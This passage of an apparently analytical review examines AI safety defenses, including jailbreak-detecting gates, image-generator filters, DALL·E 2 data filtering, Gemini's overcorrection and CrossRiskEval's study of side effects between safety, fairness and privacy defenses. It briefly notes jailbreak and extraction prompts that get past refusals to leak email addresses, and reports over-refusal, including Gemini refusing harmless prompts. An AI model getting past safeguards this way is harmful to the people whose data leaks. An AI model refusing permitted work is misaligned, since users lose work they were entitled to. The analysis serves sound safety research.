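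If so, a gate could work better by reading the activations at the end of the user's request, where the harmfulness signal sometimes survives a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from this signal and tested it on harmful prompts that had jailbroken Llama 3. It detected all the prompts that used a jailbreak template, but only 65% of those that used persuasion. Weng and colleagues point out that an attacker could also write prompts to keep FineSteer's gate closed.

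## Filters and layered safeguards around the model

Developers can also reduce harms without editing a trained model's weights or activations. They can remove harmful material from the training data, refuse some prompts, and block or rewrite outputs before the user sees them. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that filters on prompts and outputs are the quickest of these to change, because the generator needs no new training data or retraining.

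### Many categories in one classifier

An output filter can give each image x a score sᵢ(x) for each harm category i and block the image if any score exceeds that category's threshold tᵢ. One network can produce all the scores, so extending a nudity filter to gore mainly takes labeled examples and another output. The developer can be stricter about some harms than others without adding the scores together.

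Categories also interfere with each other less in a filter than in image guidance, where merging seven keyword lists left most of the nudity in place. If the scores are independent, adding a category can only block more images, but it can also increase over-refusal. If ten categories each wrongly flag 1% of harmless images, and their errors are unrelated, the filter blocks 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, of harmless images.

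This design doesn't suit stereotyping, which is a distributional harm, because sᵢ(x) depends on only one image. If 89 of every 100 generated doctors are men, a filter could balance the output by blocking 88% of the male doctors at random, leaving 11 men and 11 women. But someone would first have to measure the gender mix for each profession, and the service would discard 78 harmless images out of every 100.

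Hao and colleagues instead propose computing the entropy of the groups shown across a set of outputs, and generating more images if the entropy is too low. They generated four images per prompt in their experiments. With sets that small, a generator that draws 89% men would produce four men about 63% of the time, but even a balanced one would produce four people of the same gender 12.5% of the time. A reliable check needs larger sets or a record of earlier requests.

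A filter can also create a distributional harm. Hao and colleagues give the example of a model that responds to prompts containing "lesbian" with mostly sexual images. An output filter would block most of these, so users would see few images of lesbians. To detect such effects, they compare how often the system fails on prompts like "a CEO" and "a female CEO".

### How filtering DALL·E 2's training data removed women

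*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI filtered the hundreds of millions of captioned images collected to train its image generator. The company trained classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images because it reasoned that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

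To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and almost all of the filtered version's images showed men. OpenAI suspected this happened because the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men. It also suspected that the classifiers might be biased.

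Word counts in the captions supported this. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. A shift that small can hardly explain by itself why nearly all the CEOs became men.

OpenAI's answer was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

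w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so dogs make up a third of what remains. A dog's weight is then (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 and a cat's is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

The classifier that sets the weights must not be too accurate. Every remaining image belongs to both datasets, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognize broad categories but not reproduce the filters' individual decisions.

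After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its pictures for the prompts that had revealed the bias were much closer to the unfiltered model's, though OpenAI gives no figures for this. Reweighting aims only to undo the filters' side effect, so even a perfect correction would leave more male than female CEOs, as in the unfiltered model.

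OpenAI needed a separate procedure to address memorization. It generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred copies of training images, all of which had near-duplicates in the dataset. It then grouped similar images and kept one from each group, which removed almost a quarter of the data. A model trained on the remaining images produced no copies in the same test, and human evaluators slightly preferred its pictures.

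These procedures all act on the same dataset, but they need different information. The filters evaluate each picture alone, reweighting compares the dataset's mix of pictures before and after filtering, and deduplication compares pictures with each other.

For the next version, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for subcategories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. One aim was to reduce the bias against generating women, because the broad filters had disproportionately removed images of women.

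### Gemini and prompts that should not vary

Correcting for unequal representation can also go too far. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Elon Musk was among the critics who called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

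In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned Gemini's image generation to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images, and depictions of real people. Because Gemini has users all over the world, Google also wanted a request for football players to show a range of people. But the tuning for variety did not account for prompts that clearly should not show a range. Separately, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

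Raghavan gives no technical description of the tuning, so the case is weak evidence about which mechanism failed. It does show that a target such as "half of all doctors should be women" is incomplete without a rule for when it applies. Developers have to distinguish prompts that leave a person's appearance open from prompts where the user or the historical context determines it.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator for historical accuracy and demographic variety before releasing it in 2025. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the people's demographics are documented, the images matched expectations 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3. For open prompts about one person, the share that produced people of more than one race across 20 samples rose from 52% to 85%. Accuracy and variety both improved, although the two generators differ in many other ways.

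### Safeguards in OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI's layered safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in 2026, include two models that can each stop a request. A language model first checks whether the request violates policy. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and images going into the generator, and later the finished picture.

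These layers cover every content category that OpenAI tracks. The table shows results for six of the nine categories from OpenAI's test with hostile prompts, for the model whose overall rate was 1.09%.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
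| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

The final rates are low for different reasons. Most hate prompts led to a safe picture, so few needed to be blocked, whereas the blocking layers had to stop nearly nine in ten requests for sexual content.

The layers also miss more in some categories than in others. If every blocked request would have produced an unsafe image, the safeguards caught 99.4% of unsafe images in the sexual category but only 78% in the wrongdoing category. The true shares are probably lower, because some blocked requests might have produced harmless images. The perfect score for extremism is weak evidence because it seems to come from only 39 prompts.

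Some safeguards use the same monitor but have their own policy. OpenAI tested whether the image models could answer questions about biology and cybersecurity by writing the answers inside pictures. Neither model reached OpenAI's "High" capability level, but OpenAI applied a special policy on biological risks as a precaution. The same safety reasoning model enforces this policy. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterward for signs of biological misuse and can suspend accounts.

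Other harms have their own tools, and several of these appeared with GPT-4o's generator:

- *Child sexual abuse material.* OpenAI compares uploaded images with known material, using software from the child-safety organization Thorn, and runs a classifier to find new material.
- *Photographs of children.* At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit them. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, its classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children, but about a fifth of its "child" labels were wrong. OpenAI had deliberately tuned it to treat borderline cases as children.
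- *Artists' styles.* A request for an image in the style of a living artist triggers a refusal.
- *Public figures.* OpenAI allows pictures of adult public figures, who can ask not to be depicted.

ChatGPT Images 2.5 also marks its pictures with C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. These marks can help people recognize a fake after it has left the service, but they don't block any images.

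Neither GPT-4o nor ChatGPT Images 2.5 has a filter for stereotyping. OpenAI planned to reduce stereotyping in GPT-4o by adding more diverse examples to its post-training data. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports no test of stereotyping.

For GPT-4o's generator, the trade-off between safety and over-refusal depended on the prompts. The table shows OpenAI's results with and without refusals by the chat model that passes requests to the generator.

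| Test prompts | Safeguards | No unsafe output | Acceptable requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers trying to break the safeguards | Prompt and output blocking | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| | Blocking plus chat refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Based on real-world use | Prompt and output blocking | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| | Blocking plus chat refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe output but raised the over-refusal rate from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the more realistic prompts, they changed both rates by only 0.3 percentage points. The extra layer therefore affected mainly unusual requests, including acceptable ones that resembled an attack.

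### SafeGen: a prompt filter and a tuned generator

Filters cannot balance a generator's output, so a developer might pair one with a generator trained to be fairer. Dang, Nguyen and Pham (2025) plan this pairing in *SafeGen*, a system for schools and universities that works in English and Vietnamese.

The prompt filter is a fine-tuned version of BGE-M3, a multilingual text model. Its training data contained about 730,000 safe examples, including legal documents, and 100,000 harmful ones, including toxic comments, fake news and biased news. Prompts that pass go to Hyper-SD, a diffusion model that the researchers fine-tuned on more than 65,000 images of people, animals, flowers and vehicles.

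The filter classified 82% of the test prompts correctly and had an F1 score of 0.81, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches. The accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that passed every prompt would be right 88% of the time if the test set had the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the training data. Dang and colleagues do not report accuracy by type of harm, so the filter could be good at detecting insults and poor at detecting fake news.

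SafeGen describes "fairness-aware" fine-tuning of its image generator but does not measure the gender or race of the people in the generated pictures. Instead, it treats image-quality measures as evidence of fairness. Fine-tuning improved the FID slightly, from 23.06 to 22.08, but if the real pictures used for comparison showed mostly young women, generating mostly young women would improve the score. SafeGen combines two safeguards in one system, but the evidence covers only the filter.

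### Rewriting an answer instead of blocking it

A developer can have another model rewrite a harmful answer instead of blocking it. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, studied a small language model built for this, which they call a mitigator. It takes the user's prompt, the original answer and the name of a risk, such as social bias, violence or profanity, and produces a new answer with less of that risk. The same mitigator can therefore treat several harms, but something else has to identify the harm first.

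The researchers asked 57 people, all employees of one multinational company, to judge the rewritten answers. Everyone saw both conditions:

1. In the first stage, participants rated six rewritten answers for fairness or relevance, without seeing the originals.
2. In the second stage, they compared 12 rewritten answers with the originals, three for each of four criteria. These included the six from the first stage.

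Overall, participants chose the rewritten answer 66.8% of the time.

| Criterion | Chose the rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 88% |
| Harm removal (called "competence") | 66% |
| Relevance to the question | 63% |
| Faithfulness to the original meaning | 51% |

The result for faithfulness was not statistically different from an even split. It is also hard to interpret, because an original answer is perfectly faithful to itself. Some participants apparently confused faithfulness with relevance; one interviewee said the two overlapped.

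The 66% for harm removal is an average of three examples with very different results. Participants chose the rewritten answer 90% of the time for a question about self-defense and 98% for one about moral values, but only 9% for one about patriotism. With so few examples, a different selection could have changed the average greatly.

Participants tended to lower their scores for the rewritten answer after seeing the original beside it, although most scores changed little. One original answer told a writer that readers would judge unfashionable clothes before reading a word. The rewritten answer replaced the insult with a vague, ungrammatical sentence about creativity and trends. A rater who sees only the rewritten answer can notice that it is vague, but not that it has lost the original point.

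Candello and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the participants. Several preferred an imperfect original to a safe answer that avoided the question, for example when the user had asked whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious. Many wanted the mitigator to change only the harmful words. To do that, it would have to locate the harm within the answer, and a category label such as "social bias" does not identify the location.

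## What a defense against one risk does to the others

OpenAI's filters on DALL·E 2's training data reduced explicit images but also made a test model draw fewer women as CEOs. OpenAI checked for this kind of side effect, but researchers often test a defense (a mitigation built for one stated risk) only against that target risk. Other risks the defense might change are non-target risks. If defenses often change non-target risks, a developer who fixes each harm separately has to recheck the earlier fixes after every new one.

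### Detoxification and text about marginalized groups

DeepMind researchers found a similar side effect in language models. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried to make it less toxic. By "toxic" they meant language rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They tried three methods:

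- *Training filter.* They removed every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
- *Output filter.* The program generated up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first one that a second classifier found harmless.
- *Steering.* The program pushed the model's activations away from toxic text as it wrote.

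All three methods reduced toxicity by the usual measure. In 25 attempts per prompt, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of non-toxic prompts. The strictest training filter reduced this to 17%, the output filter to 5%, and all three methods combined to 1%. Human raters also found the text less toxic.

Toxicity classifiers often misclassify harmless text about minorities as abuse, apparently because words like "gay" are common in the abusive comments they are trained on. After the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the texts that Perspective API still flagged contained the word "gay". A training filter based on this classifier therefore probably removes many harmless documents about gay people, so the model learns less about them.

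Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Before filtering, the loss was nearly the same for Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). Filtering raised it for both, but more for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering raised their loss by more.

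These results show that the model got worse at predicting text by and about these groups. Finding out whether it also wrote more prejudiced text would require a different test.

A small change in loss doesn't rule out a large bias, either. Suppose that an output filter rejects 99% of texts about actresses and accepts everything else. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most

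−(ln ε) / n.

For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 4.6 / 100, or about 0.05 per token. The system would write about actresses about a hundredth as often as before, but the loss would barely change. Their real output filter raised the loss by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, so these similar increases don't prove that it treated the groups equally. They think less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off.

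### An explanation from other kinds of models

Defenses have similar side effects elsewhere in machine learning. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for studying these effects, gives the example of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the model harder to fool but can increase privacy and fairness risks.

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie such interactions. For instance, a defense that makes a model memorize more of its training data also helps any attack that exploits memorization. They used this idea to predict two previously unstudied interactions and confirmed both in experiments. Memorization could plausibly explain why a language model starts leaking more email addresses, but it seems less likely to explain why a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training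 against stereotypes.

### Nine measures of three risks

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 32 defended language models for side effects. Their procedure, CrossRiskEval, uses nine measures, and a higher score on any of them means more risk.

| Risk | Measure | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Average toxicity score of answers to jailbreak prompts |
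| | Misuse | Harmful instructions that the model does not refuse |
| | Exaggerated safety | Harmless requests that the model refuses |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Errors in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| | Bias agreement | Stereotyped statements that the model explicitly agrees with |
| | Bias query | Questions based on stereotypes that the model does not refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | (1 − ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation with people's judgments about privacy |
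| | Privacy query | Direct requests for private information that the model does not refuse |
| | Privacy leakage | Answers that give a person's correct email address from the Enron emails, a public collection |

If a defense targets safety, the researchers compare the six fairness and privacy scores before and after it. They treat fairness and privacy defenses in the same way, so each defended model gives six comparisons. The relative change in a score r is

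RCR = (r_after − r_before) / max(r_before, 0.001) × 100%.

They run the original and the defended model five times each, pairing runs that use the same prompts and the same random seed, which controls the random choice of words. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference between the two models is large compared with the spread of the five differences. They count a significant side effect (p < 0.05) as a conflict if the risk rose and a synergy if it fell, and treat all other results as inconclusive.

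Relative changes can mislead when the original score is tiny. In one case, a model's bias-query score rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, an increase of 200%. Meng and colleagues therefore leave a comparison out of their totals if the original score was at most 0.05 and the change was smaller than 0.05. (Going by the printed scores, this rule should exclude at least two more comparisons than it did, which is too few to alter the general picture.)

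### How common the side effects are

Meng and colleagues made 18 of the defended models themselves by applying six defenses to each of three chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B). Two of the defenses target safety, two fairness and two privacy. The other 14 came from developers who published them with a defense already in place.

| Defended models | Comparisons | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
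|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the experiment | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| Published by other developers | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) show a significant side effect, and half of all comparisons are conflicts. (The paper also gives 73 as the number of comparisons for the published models, but 84 minus the 15 excluded is 69.) In the controlled experiment, conflicts only slightly outnumber synergies. Most of the imbalance comes from the published models, which differ in size, base model and training, so it is hard to tell why they did worse.

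In the controlled experiment, the defended models' accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points, so the models had not simply broken down.

If defenses had no side effects at all, about 8 of the 166 comparisons would still come out significant by chance, so chance cannot explain 128. But a significant change can be very small. After one privacy defense, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 42.4% of stereotyped statements instead of 41.5%, and this counts as a conflict just as a doubling would. Suppose that the five differences were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points. Their average is 0.94 and their standard deviation is 0.114, so

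t = 0.94 / (0.114 / √5) ≈ 18,

far above the 2.78 needed for significance with five pairs.

The seeds also change only how answers are sampled. Meng and colleagues report results for one trained copy of each defended model, so a significant result means that this copy differs from the original. Training the same defense again might give a different result. The side effects also depend on the base model. DPO for safety raised the privacy-agreement risk by 28.3% in Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it by 8.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.3% in Gemma.

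### Fairness defenses had the worst side effects

In the controlled experiment, safety defenses produced 9 conflicts and 17 synergies, while fairness defenses produced 22 conflicts and 8 synergies. Privacy defenses were nearly balanced, with 11 and 12. The counts also depend on which risk the defense affects:

| Target of the defense | Effect on safety | Effect on fairness | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
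| Safety | – | 2 conflicts, 8 synergies | 7 conflicts, 9 synergies |
| Fairness | 8 conflicts, 6 synergies | – | 14 conflicts, 2 synergies |
| Privacy | 6 conflicts, 6 synergies | 5 conflicts, 6 synergies | – |

Fairness defenses usually worsened privacy, but privacy defenses had mixed effects on fairness. A developer who needs both fairness and privacy therefore cannot infer the effect of one defense from the effect of the other.

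Some defenses against one risk make another much worse. Task Vector, a fairness defense, changes a model's weights using a weight difference learned in a separate training run. With Task Vector applied, Llama-3.1-8B answered 77.7% of direct requests for private information, up from 46.2%. The rate rose from 5.0% to 19.9% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 2.4% to 26.3% in Gemma.

Defenses against the same risk can affect other risks differently. NPO and RMU both make a model unlearn private information, but in Llama-3.2-1B, NPO increased misuse by 35.2%, while RMU reduced it by 8.4%. Because only two defenses were tested for each risk, the difference between fairness and safety defenses may partly reflect which ones the researchers chose.

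### A model that refuses direct questions but leaks more

The measures for a single risk can also disagree. Safe Unlearning trains a model to forget how to answer harmful requests, and its developers published a version of Mistral-7B treated this way. Meng and colleagues compared it with the original model:

| Measure | Original Mistral | After Safe Unlearning | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
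| Privacy query | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Privacy leakage | 0.338 | 0.541 | +60.1% |
| Privacy agreement | 0.458 | 0.334 | −27.1% |
| Bias query | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Bias agreement | 0.191 | 0.488 | +155.5% |

Both versions refused every direct request for private information. But when the researchers prompted them with phrases like "the email address of [name] is", the defended model gave the correct address much more often. Its judgments about privacy nevertheless moved closer to people's. A developer could therefore conclude that privacy was unchanged, worse or better, depending on the measure. The fairness results also depend on the measure, since the defended model still refused every question based on a stereotype but agreed with far more stereotyped statements.

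The leakage scores were identical in all five runs, to three decimal places. Five identical runs give no more information than one, and a t-test isn't meaningful when the differences have no spread. An increase of 20 percentage points is still large, but it is less clear that it reflects memory. Some of the prompts included real names and addresses as examples, and addresses within a company often follow a pattern, so a model could guess some of them. Safe Unlearning may have made Mistral better at continuing such a pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could ask the model for the addresses of invented employees and see how often it produces one in the usual format.

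Direct questions and extraction also gave different results in the controlled experiment. Safe Unlearning reduced Llama-3.2-1B's privacy-query score by 31.4% but increased its leakage by 13.0%.

### Safe RLHF and the effect of general caution

One of the 14 published models was trained with Safe RLHF, which combines all harms into a single score that could in principle fall while privacy got worse. Meng and colleagues found little sign of this. The original Alpaca model answered 6.8% of direct requests for private information and agreed with 21.0% of stereotyped statements. The Safe RLHF model answered none of the requests and agreed with 14.5% of the statements. Its errors in recognizing stereotypes did not change, and its privacy-agreement risk rose by only 1.9%.

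But leakage barely improved, falling from 51.6% to 50.0%. The model had learned to refuse direct requests for private information, yet extraction prompts still worked about half the time. So a single cost seems to have improved behavior that refusal can fix without removing much of what the model had memorized.

General caution could produce many of the apparent synergies. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on misuse, bias query and privacy query. It would also score perfectly on bias agreement, because that measure counts only explicit agreement.

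The results for safety defenses fit this explanation. Six of their eight synergies with fairness come from bias agreement, which fell in every combination of defense and base model. Refusing cannot improve a model's score on bias recognition, and on that measure the same defenses helped Llama-3.1-8B slightly, hurt Gemma slightly and left Llama-3.2-1B unchanged. Agreeing with fewer stereotypes is still an improvement for users, but it isn't good evidence that the safety defense changed how the model represents social groups.

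A test of over-refusal would help here, and CrossRiskEval includes one, called "exaggerated safety". But because the test counts as a safety measure, Meng and colleagues report it only for fairness and privacy defenses, not for safety defenses, which are the most likely to make a model refuse too much.

Automatic refusal detection may also fail for some models. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released without chat training, was recorded as refusing 79.6% of harmless requests but only about 31% of harmful instructions. A model that has never learned to refuse is unlikely to turn down so many harmless requests. The classifier probably counts some rambling or irrelevant answers as refusals, which would make the results for defenses built on this model less reliable.

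### Whether any further training would do the same

Any further training might weaken a model's earlier safety training, so the side effects might have little to do with the defense. Meng and colleagues checked this for four conflicts by training the original models on the math problems in GSM8K, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the defense.

| Model and defense | Affected measure | Change after the defense | Change after math training |
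|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO (privacy) | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector (fairness) | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Math training reduced the risk in two cases and increased it less than the defense did in the other two. (In the second row, the printed scores of 0.32 and 0.38 imply an increase of about 18% rather than 10.1%, but that is still less than the defense's 35.7%.) So the content of the defense seems to matter.

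The comparison is somewhat biased because the researchers selected cases in which the defense had clearly increased the risk. Almost any other training would probably appear to have a smaller effect. Math problems also have little in common with the defenses' training data. Harmless text about gender or personal information would be a stricter control because it would show whether the subject matter alone changes the scores.

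### Freezing the neurons behind a conflict

Meng and colleagues also looked for the cause of some conflicts inside the models. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number, and training for one risk may alter neurons that also affect another. Their method, Conflict-Aware Freezing, works as follows:

1. For each of the two risks, the researchers choose a word that signals a risky answer, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful instruction. They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of that word.
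2. They keep the highest-ranked neurons for each risk, between 0.3% and 2.2% of the total, and find those on both lists.
3. They raise and lower the activation of each shared neuron. If raising it increases one risk and reduces the other, they call the neuron "conflict-entangled".
4. They train the defense again from the original model, but keep the weights leading into and out of these neurons fixed.

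Suppose raising a neuron's activation makes a model less likely to agree with a privacy violation but more likely to give a biased answer. A fairness defense would tend to lower that activation and so weaken privacy. If the neuron's weights are fixed, training has to reduce bias through other neurons.

The evidence from shared neurons is mixed on whether harms have a common signal. When the researchers compared privacy and misuse in Llama-3.2-1B, 133 shared neurons moved both risks in the same direction and 83 moved them in opposite directions. Suppressing all the neurons that promote one risk would therefore lower the other risk through some neurons and raise it through others. However, the researchers measured risk by the probability of a single word, which is only a rough proxy.

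To test whether the conflict-entangled neurons matter, the researchers reset them to their original activations in the defended models. In five cases, this reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase in the risky word's probability. Resetting random neurons with similar activation levels from the same layers reversed almost none of it. This is fairly good evidence that the conflict-entangled neurons contribute to the conflicts.

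Freezing them during training also reduced the side effects in all five cases:

| Model and defense | Affected measure | Original model | Usual defense | Defense with freezing | Increase offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78.5% |
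| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196.4% |

The last column is the share of the increase that freezing removed, so 196.4% means the risk fell below its original level. Each defense still met its standard for the target risk, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the original model's. The method froze only 52 to 165 neurons per model and needed no extra training data for the defense.

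The percentages make some results look better than they are. For bias recognition, 100% means removing an increase of less than one percentage point. The result for Gemma is odd, because preventing a harmful change should at best return the risk to its starting level. Perhaps the second training run turned out differently. Freezing an equal number of random neurons would have helped check this, but Meng and colleagues report results for random neurons only in the resetting test.

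A developer also has to know which risk to protect before freezing any neurons, since the neurons to freeze depend on the pair of risks. The results cover only the one affected measure in each case, so freezing might have made one of the other measures worse instead.

### What other methods' tests would reveal

Most of the defenses in CrossRiskEval target a single risk, and each is tested on its own. The results show that separate defenses are often not independent, but they don't show what happens when a developer combines two of them in one model. *Amulet* treats conflicts between defenses as a separate problem. CrossRiskEval also leaves out filters around the model. An output filter that blocks hateful answers doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the same kind of conflict, though it can still block harmless text about minorities.

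For most methods that target several harms, the available evidence about side effects comes from the developers' own tests, which often miss such effects. Nguyen and colleagues note that earlier attempts to improve several attributes together often caused excessive refusal, but the main tests of their own method, MAT-Steer, don't measure refusal directly. In their tests of longer answers, MAT-Steer's answer won if it had the higher average score across five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, so it could win despite being less correct.

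Weng and colleagues tested FineSteer for over-refusal only in the version that defends against jailbreaks. The version that corrects false answers steers the model differently and might have other side effects.

Testing a model on harms outside its training data can also change which method looks best. Del Pinal and colleagues found that their four constitutions ranked differently after training on many harms than after training on one. They argue that developers should consider how well training transfers to new harms when choosing a method, because users will eventually make requests that nobody anticipated.

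The table compares the main tests of each method. "Indirectly" means that the researchers scored helpfulness, which would usually fall if a model refused too often, but did not separately test the model on harmless requests that look harmful.

| Method | Harms targeted | Other harms tested | Over-refusal tested | How results appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional training | One category or a mixture | Yes, for models trained on one category, but not copyright | No | By category and averaged |
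| Safe RLHF | 14 categories in one cost | Fairness and privacy, later, in CrossRiskEval | Indirectly | Averaged over all harms |
| MAP, in the Llama 2 demonstration | Harmlessness as a single value | No | Indirectly | One harmlessness score |
| Safe-completions | Illicit behavior, hate, sensitive information and erotic content | No | Indirectly | By category, with human ratings for illicit behavior only |
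| MAT-Steer | False answers, toxicity and bias | No | Indirectly, for written answers | By attribute for multiple-choice questions, averaged for written answers |
| FineSteer | Jailbreaks and false answers | No | Yes, for the jailbreak version | By type of attack, not by harm |
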